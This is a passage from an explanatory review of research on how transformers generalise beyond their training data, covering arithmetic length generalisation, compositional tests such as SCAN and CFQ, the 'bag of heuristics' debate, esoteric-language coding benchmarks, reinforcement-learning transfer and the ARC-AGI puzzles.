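Abacus embeddings helped models handle longer numbers, where the place of each digit matters, but made longer lists harder for them. They helped with other tasks roughly to the extent that those tasks posed the same problem the embeddings were built to solve. McLeish and colleagues didn't test them on ordinary language.

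### Reaching long sums in small steps

A model can also learn to do long sums without special marking of digits. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model trained on sums of a certain length can often do slightly longer ones.

They first trained a small transformer on two million correct sums with numbers of 1 to 16 digits, written with the units first. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17-digit numbers, and they trained it further on these answers together with the original data. They repeated the process with 18-digit numbers, and so on. Nobody corrected the answers, but the model became nearly perfect at adding numbers of up to 100 digits.

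Errors don't have to build up from round to round, because a model can learn the general pattern and treat a few wrong answers as exceptions. If each round did lose just 1% of the previous round's accuracy, only 43% would remain after the 84 rounds from 16 to 100 digits. Lee and colleagues tested how well the model tolerates wrong answers by adding some on purpose. The model tolerated them up to a point, and then its accuracy collapsed. It tolerated more of them in later rounds, and random wrong answers did less harm than ones that resembled its own mistakes.

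On harder tasks, the method failed without some way to remove wrong answers. For sums in the usual order, with the most significant digit first, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Wrong answers often had missing digits, so the researchers discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, a model that started from 10-digit sums was more than 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits.

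For multiplication, they also trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. This works because the models tend to make different mistakes. On one set of problems slightly beyond the training range, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. With both filters, the method extended multiplication from 5-digit to 9-digit numbers. The training answers included the intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues say that without these steps the models don't generalise even slightly beyond their training range, so the process can't start.

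As training went on, the models could go further beyond their training data in each round, so the steps could get longer. A faster schedule reached 10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, Lee and colleagues chose the step lengths in their fast schedules for addition and copying based on accuracy on test problems, information a developer wouldn't normally have.

This seems to be good evidence for general methods. The same loop worked for addition, copying strings and finding paths through mazes, with a standard architecture. But people still had to supply problems in order of difficulty, and the length filter relies on knowing that harder problems have longer answers. It is less clear how to order questions about law or medicine by difficulty in such small steps. The model also extends its own training distribution only a little at a time, since it has already trained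 on 99-digit numbers by the time it adds 100-digit ones. This gradual process resembles Byrnes's account of how people got to microchips.

### Predicting which tasks extend

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) propose a way to predict on which tasks a transformer will generalise to longer inputs. They use RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, includes only operations they expect transformers to learn easily.

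They conjecture that a fully trained transformer will probably extend a task to greater lengths under three conditions:

- A single transformer can represent the correct rule for every length.
- The rule has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then goes wrong on longer inputs.

Counting from one number to another meets these conditions. Given 2 and 5, the model should write 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program looks up the two limits, stops if the last number written equals the upper limit, and otherwise writes the next number. None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100.

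According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), sorting and finding the most common symbol also have such programs and generalise well to longer inputs. Addition and parity (deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones) have no known program of this kind and generalise badly. Copying a string generalises well only if no symbol repeats, probably because a model can copy by finding the last symbol it wrote in the original string and writing the one after it. In 7375, 7 is followed by 3 in one place and 5 in another, so this method doesn't determine which to write.

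The conjecture led to some practical improvements. Zhou and colleagues changed how they wrote out addition and parity problems so that short programs could solve them, and the models then generalised to longer problems in both tasks. "Looped Transformers for Length Generalization" instead runs the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer problems, to make up for the missing loops.

One problem with simplicity as an inductive bias is that the simplest rule depends on the language used to write the rules. The conjecture also suggests an answer, which is that the relevant language for a transformer might be one that matches its architecture. But Zhou and colleagues claim only that short programs predict success, not that the trained model contains such a program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large, randomly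 initialised transformer mixes many computations together. It is also hard to be sure that a task has no short program, since someone may find one later.

The conjecture also doesn't limit what repeated training can achieve. Lee and colleagues trained models to copy strings made up of only the ten digits, so every string longer than ten had a repeated digit. The models still learned, in small steps, to copy strings of more than 120 digits.

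### New combinations of known words

A problem can go beyond the training data by being longer, but it can also combine familiar parts in a new way. In SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a model has to translate commands into actions. For example, "turn left twice and jump" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP.

In the best-known version, "Add jump", the training data include many combinations of other commands but hardly any with "jump". The model then has to translate commands such as "jump twice". People find this trivial, but a standard transformer got only 1% right.

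Researchers designed several architectures for this test. One of them, CGPS, processes the meaning of each word separately from the order of the actions. It can learn from other commands that "X twice" means doing X two times, then substitute "jump" for X. It got 98.8% of the test commands right.

*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this success carried over to CFQ, a larger dataset in which a model translates English questions into database queries. A typical question is "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?", where the codes stand for people and films. The test questions use the same grammatical rules as the training questions but combine them as differently as possible. One version of SCAN also separates its training and test examples this way.

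Furrer and colleagues compared CGPS with T5, a general language model that had been pretrained on ordinary English text.

| Model | SCAN, "Add jump" | SCAN, longer outputs | SCAN, new mixtures of rules | CFQ, new mixtures of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 17.8% |
| CGPS | 98.8% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| Small T5, not pretrained | 1.4% | 19.4% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
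| Small T5, pretrained | 84.1% | 10.9% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Largest T5, pretrained | 98.3% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 40.9% |

CGPS did worse on CFQ than the standard transformer. CGPS is built on the assumption that each action comes from a single word, which is true in SCAN, but many symbols in CFQ's database queries don't correspond to any one word in the question. Pretraining nearly matched CGPS on "Add jump" and also helped on CFQ, though the largest model still got most CFQ questions wrong.

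Furrer and colleagues think pretraining helps mainly because the model learns which words are similar and can replace one another. T5's pretraining data included many English sentences with "jump", so the word isn't really new to it. This would also explain why pretraining didn't help with longer outputs, and even made them harder.

This is fairly strong evidence that the CGPS design was too narrow, but weaker evidence about specialised architectures in general. The only other specialised architecture that Furrer and colleagues tested on CFQ was designed for learning algorithms, and it scored 2.8%. Two newer systems, LANE and Synth, had solved even the SCAN test with longer outputs, but nobody had yet adapted them to CFQ.

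Later methods did much better with general models. In 2022, Denny Zhou, Nathanael Schärli and colleagues introduced least-to-most prompting, in which a language model splits a command into simpler ones and translates these in order, using its earlier answers. With only 14 worked examples, a model from OpenAI got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN they tried, including the one with longer outputs. Ordinary step-by-step prompting reached 16%. That same year, Andrew Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues got 95% on CFQ with a more elaborate version. It also solved simpler parts first, but people had to design new prompts for splitting up the questions.

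In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported using meta-learning to train a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks. Words changed meaning from task to task, so the model had to work out the meanings from a few examples each time. It then made almost no mistakes on SCAN tests like "Add jump", but it still failed on longer outputs. A general architecture can therefore learn to combine words systematically if its training rewards that skill, though somebody has to design the tasks.

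In 2026, scores on SCAN and CFQ are weak evidence of how well the latest language models combine familiar parts, because both datasets have been public for years and a new model may have trained on the answers. A fair test would need a new artificial language, and even a high score on it would not show whether the model could handle a much richer one.

### Does extrapolating far require an exact rule?

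To explain all these results, Rocha and colleagues propose that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the rule it applies when answering has the same structure as the process that generated the data. For the curve y = x², a program that multiplies x by itself meets this condition, but a network that joins many short straight lines doesn't, however closely it fits the training points.

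The criterion concerns how a system answers, not how it learns. For example, one system searches for a logical rule by gradual adjustments, as in a neural network, but then extracts the rule and discards the network. Its creators trained it on the integers from 0 to 6 and reported that the resulting program worked for integers of any size. The criterion also allows for uncertainty, since a program can calculate a probability exactly.

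Rocha and colleagues add the rule that, in a system with several parts, an answer has the limits of every fitted part used to calculate it, but not those of other parts. They trained some networks to predict a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre. These networks computed the distance exactly but had to learn how the quantity depends on it. Their average error was 0.046 in directions absent from the training data but 4.88 at new distances, where the average error of ordinary networks was 2.42.

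The results on shortest paths fit the criterion well. Taking a minimum is an exact part of the Bellman-Ford algorithm, and ReLU networks can represent the remaining addition exactly. The failure of CGPS on CFQ also fits, because the structure built into CGPS matched SCAN but not database queries. The criterion also fits the finding that models that write programs are better at precise ARC puzzles than models that predict the answer directly.

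Addition is a harder case for the criterion. Rocha and colleagues argue that small errors grow when a system chains fitted parts together. If each stage doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001, the total could reach about 105 after 20 stages. But a transformer that writes out a sum chooses a whole digit at each step. If the right digit scores 9.8 instead of 10 and every other digit scores below 5, the transformer still writes the right digit, and the error disappears.

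There are also only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so the training data can easily include all of them. A fitted network could get every combination right and apply them to numbers of any length, provided it always found the right digits. McLeish and colleagues thought finding the digits was the hard part, and their model still learns to do this from the training data.

Such a network may have the same structure as addition and therefore meet the criterion. But the criterion risks becoming circular if one can attribute the right structure to any network after seeing it extrapolate. To avoid this, one would have to determine from the network's design or trained weights whether the structure matches, before testing whether it extrapolates.

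The addition experiments don't refute the criterion in its strict form. Neither McLeish and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues showed perfect accuracy at every length, and Zhou and colleagues say they don't expect it. Rocha and colleagues state that their criterion is not a theorem and that a fitted system could refute it by matching a suitable rule exactly, without getting worse, on shifts that an adversary chooses. A system that adds 100-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time after training on 20 digits would fail this test, but most people would say it had generalised.

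The criterion is also hard to apply where nobody knows an exact rule, such as for deciding whether a sketch shows a dog. Yet CLIP models that had never trained on sketches recognised some of them. The criterion is most plausible when answers must be exactly right for inputs very far from the training data, and much less plausible as a condition for all OOD generalisation.

Even where an exact rule exists, a system has to find it. In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues gave a search program 1,200 points from the function sin(x² + y²) and a fixed set of mathematical operations. The program recovered the formula. Because the function repeats as x² + y² grows, the training data already determined the answers to 56% of the distant test cases. An ensemble of neural networks did badly on these cases, and a method that measures distance from the training data would have given no answer for them.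 When the researchers removed sine from the permitted operations, the program returned a wrong formula. That formula's error on the training data was much larger, so a careful user could have noticed the problem.

A language model with access to a calculator or a programming language already meets part of the criterion. If someone asks it to total a long list of expenses, it can write a short program and get an exact sum, however many digits the numbers have. It still relies on what it learned in training to decide which items count as expenses.

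## Whether many narrow heuristics add up to a general ability

Rocha and colleagues think that reliable extrapolation requires an exact rule, either built into the system or supplied by a calculator. Others expect that a large enough collection of rough, narrow rules can also extrapolate reliably. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether a model has a general ability or only learned heuristics, because the ability would consist of the heuristics.

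### The heuristics hypothesis

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, presents a deliberately strong form of the view that many narrow heuristics add up to a general ability. It defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function that a network has learned from its training data. One heuristic might raise the score for "dog" when earlier layers have detected a dog's ears and snout. Another might look up the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Each layer applies many heuristics, and later layers use their results.

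The post claims that neural networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that didn't occur in the training data, and that any planning or search they do uses heuristics too. It also claims that learning more heuristics, and how to combine them, is enough to reach artificial general intelligence and go beyond it. The author is less confident about the second claim, and later replaced it with a prediction that neural networks will keep combining heuristics in this way for the next ten years, however powerful the networks become.

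Narrow heuristics can add up to a broader ability if a model can combine them in new ways. Twenty heuristics can form 6,840 different chains of three without repeats, and a model could learn all twenty from training data that contain only a few of those chains. But a model that has learned the heuristics won't necessarily be able to combine them. The standard transformer that learned "turn left twice" and "jump" still couldn't translate "jump twice".

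The author admits that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because any computation, even an exact algorithm, breaks down into simple functions if one allows enough of them. A commenter pointed out that a computer isn't easy to understand just because it is built from logic gates that are. The commenter suggested adding limits, such as each heuristic depending on fewer than five others, so that the hypothesis would predict something.

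In 2024, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy came close to testing this by asking GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in ordinary text, so a model with a separate trick for each shift should do best at 13. A model that moves letters one place at a time should instead do best at a shift of 1, because it has fewer chances to make a mistake. GPT-4 did better at small shifts than at larger ones, but it also did unusually well at 13.

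Another commenter cited this as evidence that language models do some real step-by-step reasoning. The author replied that a heuristic for moving a letter one place, which the model can repeat only a limited number of times, would explain the same evidence equally well. By this point they seem to disagree mostly about words. Success on OOD cases depends on how many times the model can repeat the step and whether it can combine that step with others in new ways.

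### One subtraction, many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of four language models, with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, to find out how such models do arithmetic. Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158.

Llama3-8B, the model studied most closely, treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it doesn't process the digits in separate columns. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position where the answer will appear. In the second half of the network, individual neurons respond to patterns in the problem. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of just one number in the problem, such as 226 being even.

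Several neurons can together produce the answer 158 even if none of them computes it. As a simplified illustration, suppose that one neuron raises the scores of 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of 140 to 160. 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. If each neuron adds 2 to a score, and probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, then 158 gets a probability of 14% among the numbers from 0 to 1,000. With three neurons of each type, it gets 97%.

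Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern, such as results within a certain range. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy on a given problem fell much more when they switched off neurons for several of its patterns than when they switched off the same number of neurons for patterns it didn't have.

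The problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than the ones it got right, but together those heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from throughout training, the same mechanism already explained most of the arithmetic in the earliest version that did arithmetic well, and it developed gradually from there. So Pythia doesn't seem to have started with heuristics and then replaced them with an algorithm.

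These findings support the first half of the heuristics hypothesis quite well. About 500,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers add up to no more than 1,000, and the model handles most of these sums with a few thousand neurons, so it can't be storing a separate answer for each. The rules are narrow, but they overlap, and together they cover far more cases than any rule does alone.

However, these heuristics cover only a limited range of numbers. A neuron that recognises results between 150 and 180 doesn't help a model add seven-digit numbers. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture. They also say that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently, since the methods children learn in school depend on separate digits. In column-by-column addition, a model could use a bag of heuristics to add each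 column while still following a general procedure overall.

### Predicting orbits without recovering gravity

Good predictions also don't show which rule a model has learned. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

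Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits to test whether learning to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would lead it to Newton's laws. They varied the masses, positions and speeds so that the orbits resembled those of known planets around other stars. The model received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

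Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little more on a small dataset giving the force on a planet at each point of its path. A model that already represented gravity should have needed only a few such examples to get the other forces right, but this one got them badly wrong. They also used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's predictions. The resulting formula did not resemble Newton's law and differed for each sample of solar systems. They conclude that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics.

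A similar test used models that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers assigned arbitrary labels to board positions, trained each model on a few of them, and looked at how it labelled the rest. If a model represents the board, two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should get the same label, and sequences that lead to different positions should often get different ones. Instead, the models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. That was all they needed for the original task, but two different positions can allow the same next moves.

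It is less clear what the orbit result implies about learning in general. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other because it is tiny compared with the sun's. Without it, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same paths, so nothing in the training data favoured one over the other. As with the two rules that agree about every European beetle, the choice depended on inductive bias. The model might have learned more from a few solar systems with planets heavy enough to disturb each other than from many thousands of ordinary ones. The failure is still worrying for anyone who hopes that accurate prediction alone leads to understanding, since real training data often fit more than one rule equally well.

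A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), notes that the original model failed even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and looks for the reason in the model's inductive biases. One change it tests is limiting the model to the most recent positions. A model that sees a long stretch of the path can fit an ellipse to it, but one that sees only the last few points has to work out how the force is changing the planet's velocity. Transformers with this restriction developed an internal representation of the force. The restriction is a targeted heuristic that succeeded, and it is fairly broad, because much of physics lets one predict the future from the present state without the history.

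### When training produces a rule instead

Varied training data can also make a model rely less on stored answers and more on a rule. In 2023, Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied this with linear regression. In each problem, a transformer received up to 16 examples of inputs with noisy outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. A list of eight weights, fixed within each problem, determined how the outputs depended on the inputs. The model's own parameters didn't change between problems, so it had to infer each list from the examples. The researchers varied the number of different lists in the training data.

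A model can solve these problems in two ways. It can store the lists from training and, for each new problem, average them with more weight on those that fit the examples. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any list. With a single input and a single weight, ridge regression estimates the weight as

Σxy / (Σx² + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the weights in general have variance 1.

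Suppose a model was trained only on problems with weights of 1 and 3, and is then given one where the true weight is 5 and σ² is 0.25. After one example with x = 1 and y = 5, the storing method estimates the weight as almost exactly 3, the nearest value it has stored. More examples don't help, because 5 isn't among the stored weights. Ridge regression estimates 4 after one example and 4.92 after 16 such examples.

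Raventós and colleagues found that with few different lists in training, the transformer behaved like the storing method and failed on new lists. Somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000 lists, it switched to behaving like ridge regression and solved new problems almost as well as possible. The storing method would still have done slightly better on the training problems, so the model generalised by not fitting its training distribution perfectly.

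The new lists came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training lists, so only their content was new, not their format. More training can also replace a general rule like this with a narrower one if the data are not varied enough. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues reported in 2025 that transformers trained on an intermediate number of lists first behave like ridge regression and later specialise in the lists they have seen.

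Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied a simpler rule and also measured it inside the model. The model sees an example such as "pen cup cup", followed by "key hat", and has to continue with "hat". If the example is "pen cup pen" instead, the right continuation is "key". The words are arbitrary, so the model has to detect which of the first two words the third one repeats.

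To test whether a model represented this pattern separately from the words, Li and Webb averaged its internal activity at the third word over many examples of each pattern. Then, in a new problem, they swapped one average for the other without changing any words. If the model used an abstract representation of the pattern, the swap should change its answer from "hat" to "key". They counted how often this happened at the point in training when each model first became accurate.

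| Words in the vocabulary | Patterns in training | Answers changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

With 100 words and two patterns, the model solved new problems correctly but seems to have relied on statistics about particular words. When Li and Webb kept training the models with small vocabularies long after they had become accurate, the abstract mechanism eventually appeared in them too. Carroll and colleagues saw the opposite order, so longer training may not always favour the general rule.

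In another experiment, Li and Webb trained models on patterns in which half of the words appeared only as the first word and the other half only as the second, so a model could solve every training problem by learning which words belong where. They then reversed these roles for the test. Models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but those with a large vocabulary passed, even though this shortcut would have solved all their training problems too. This is presumably because learning 10,000 separate associations is harder than learning one rule.

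The internal measure and the behaviour don't match perfectly. As the share of words with a fixed role rose from 0 to 100%, the swap's success rate fell from 98% to almost zero. Yet models with large vocabularies still passed the reversed test at every level. Some models may have learned a rule in a form that this swap doesn't detect.

Variety in the data mattered more than the design of the network. Transformers without some of their characteristic parts still developed the mechanism, and so did a plain network with no attention, though it took about twice as long to reach full accuracy. This fits Jang's advice to put effort into diverse data rather than clever architectures. But Li and Webb used small models and artificial tasks, and their models reproduced only part of the machinery that other researchers have found in large language models.

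These experiments suggest that the heuristics hypothesis is too simple, at least if "heuristics" means rules tied to particular content. The same network can learn word-by-word associations or a rule that ignores the words, and the variety of its training data strongly influences which one it learns. The experiments also give some support to the earlier argument that broad training selects for general abilities.

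### Whether success on one test predicts success on another

If broad training gives a model one general ability to cope with unfamiliar cases, a model that improves on one out-of-distribution test should improve on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models of several sizes on 32 to 128 examples from one dataset, then tested them on seven others.

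After fine-tuning on the dataset SNLI, the largest model of each family often did well on some of the other datasets and no better than chance (50%) on the rest.

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the training dataset) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

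Someone who tested only on SciTail would think that OPT generalises better, and someone who tested only on PAWS would think the opposite.

Boglioni and colleagues also tracked each model's test scores during fine-tuning. Scores on different tests tend to rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, they estimated the expected score on each test from the model's accuracy on its training dataset at that point, and subtracted it from the actual score. If a model is expected to get 60% on one test and 55% on another but gets 65% and 50%, the differences are +5 and −5 percentage points. They then calculated how these differences correlated between tests over the course of training.

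The correlations between out-of-distribution (OOD) tests followed no overall pattern. Two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models didn't show stronger correlations. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning changes OOD generalisation as a single quantity.

The study is weaker evidence about general ability in a broader sense. Its method compares versions of the same model from a single fine-tuning run and deliberately removes whatever makes a model better at the whole task. In the raw scores, the largest OPT model beat the smallest on most tests. The experiments also cover only one task and models that were already far from the frontier in 2025. The lesson that one OOD test isn't enough to show that a model generalises probably applies much more widely.

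### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming allows a sharper test, because the problem can stay the same while only the language changes. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) asks models to solve 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence, in five esoteric languages, which people invented mostly for fun. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move a pointer along a row of cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and programs in Shakespeare look like plays.

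All five languages can express any program that Python can, but there is very little code in them for models to learn from. Sharma and Chopra counted about 685,000 public projects tagged as Python on GitHub, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. AI companies also have little reason to train models on languages that nobody uses at work.

An early version of *EsoLang-Bench* reported an overall score of 3.8% for the best model, compared with about 90% on equivalent Python problems. In the revised version, the best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages, even though the prompts included documentation for the language. Adding three solved examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. In the rarest languages, most programs failed before they started to run. In Brainfuck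 and Befunge-98, the models more often wrote programs that ran but did the wrong thing.

A later test weakened this evidence for the sceptics. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems in four of the languages to coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order, with no limit on how often it ran its programs, and could submit up to three answers per problem. The scores below are for the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting. In the earlier test, it could revise each program up to five times after seeing the errors.

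| Language | Up to five revisions | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |

Part of the explanation is that the agent often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly. It tested these programs and reused the useful parts in later problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the same. On one problem, it first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed every test. The prompts hadn't suggested this strategy.

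When Sharma and colleagues prohibited programs that generate Brainfuck code, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those written in Python. So the agents succeeded mostly by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Still, GPT-5.4 had solved only 5 problems without the agent's tools, so practice and feedback seem to have helped even without generators.

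Tools alone weren't enough for a high score. Six agents that scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, a common test of fixing bugs in Python projects, ranged from 11% to nearly 100% on this benchmark. Advice didn't help the weaker agents much either. When Sharma and colleagues described the strong agents' strategy in words to Claude Sonnet 4.6, it solved 12 Brainfuck problems, the same number as before. It solved 64 when they gave it a small library of helper code, taken mainly from Opus's work and containing no solved problems. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

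Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. The library is a targeted heuristic, useful only for generating code in these languages, and it helped two of the models enormously. But nobody had to anticipate the need for it, because a general model wrote it during the test after seeing what failed. The LessWrong sceptic's worry about "specialized hacks" is much weaker if a system can produce its own.

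The sceptic could reply that writing code generators is an ordinary technique with many examples in the training data, and that the agents could check every attempt by running it. Both points are fair, and many unfamiliar tasks have neither an interpreter that reports errors within a second nor a familiar language to translate from.

### Training on one job after another

AI companies rely partly on models to invent strategies as they go, but they also train them with reinforcement learning in large numbers of environments. These are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, such as filling in a spreadsheet or booking a flight on a copy of a website. People disagree about whether this training leads to general ability or is a sign that models lack it.

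Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton and Sutskever, argued in a December 2025 essay that building skills into models one by one is a bad sign. He wrote that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in building in each skill beforehand, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. In one of his examples, a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain type of cell. An image-recognition model can be trained to do this, but it wouldn't be worth building a separate training process for how one laboratory prepares its slides and for every other small part of the job.

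In his interview with Patel, Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but does less well in their later career than a student who practised for 100 hours and also did well in contests. On this view, the first student's contest results are weak evidence of ability at other work, because the training was aimed so directly at contests.

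The opposite view is that the companies haven't trained on enough jobs yet. In July 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, compared reinforcement learning to language models before GPT-3. Developers fine-tuned those models separately for each task, until training on a much broader range of text produced one that could pick up new tasks from a few examples. They expect the same to happen with thousands of varied environments, and estimate that the tasks needed would take a person about 10,000 years to do. By the same measure, they put the maths training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, at about six years. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this being true, but the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues show that a threshold in task variety is at least possible.

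Patel's dilemma leaves out an option if models start to learn new jobs easily once they have been trained on enough of them. Training on one job after another would look like a series of patches until the model reached that threshold. We therefore couldn't tell from a lack of general learning today whether such a threshold exists.

Several controlled studies have measured how well the effects of reinforcement learning carry over to conditions that differ from training. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while training on worked solutions lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task where the directions were changed for the test, reinforcement learning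 raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on solutions lowered it to 1.3%. The training method clearly affected performance under the changed rules, though the gain from reinforcement learning in the card game was small.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar with real benchmarks. Of more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning, most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. But when the researchers trained the same model on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or worked solutions, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over fairly well to other subjects, while training on worked solutions often made the model worse at them.

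Transfer also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning in six domains. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved even when the training was in other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only when the model was trained in that domain. Practice in one job may therefore not help much with the jobs that most need it, because little has been written about them.

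Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped models solve harder versions of the mathematics problems they had trained on. It helped much less when a problem combined two skills the models had practised separately, and hardly at all when the familiar method no longer worked and the models had to find a different one.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of breadth. They built 400 environments that generate problems and adjust their difficulty to the model. Training on more environments consistently improved results on environments the model hadn't trained on. Training a strong small model on all 400 raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.4 points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.5 points, while using more than three times the computation.

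The studies support a modest version of the Mechanize view. Reinforcement learning does transfer, and varied environments help, but mostly on tasks that resemble the training or that the model already knew a good deal about. The studies used fairly small open models and far less training than the leading companies can afford, so a threshold could still lie beyond the range they tested. Nearly all the environments were puzzles, mathematics or code, with answers that a program can check. Evidence that training on accounting, logistics and customer support made a model quicker to learn the biologist's job would bear much more directly on Patel's argument. An experiment could test this by keeping whole occupations out of the training and measuring how much practice the model needs in each of them as the number of other occupations grows.

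## Evidence from unfamiliar puzzles and games

Keeping whole occupations out of a model's training would be expensive and hard to enforce. Inventing new puzzles and games is much easier. François Chollet and his colleagues do this for the ARC-AGI series, which tests how efficiently a system learns new tasks.

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles with coloured grids. One puzzle might have three examples with green outlines on a black background, where the output is the same grid with the inside of every outline coloured yellow. The test grid contains a U-shaped outline, open at the top. The U should stay empty if the rule is to fill closed shapes, but it should be filled if the rule is to colour every black cell between two green cells in the same row. Both rules may fit all three examples, so the solver has to choose a hypothesis with almost no data.

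Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 has its own rule and requires only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle from the first set and about five minutes for one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation keeps some of the puzzles hidden for official scoring.

### From hand-written operations to general models

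The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winners wrote a library of simple grid operations by hand, and their program tried combinations until one fitted the examples. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Most leading systems worked in a similar way for the next three years.

The computation this method needs grows rapidly with the length of the chains it searches. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 chains of two but 100 million chains of four. More searching doesn't help if a puzzle needs an operation that isn't in the library and that no combination can reproduce.

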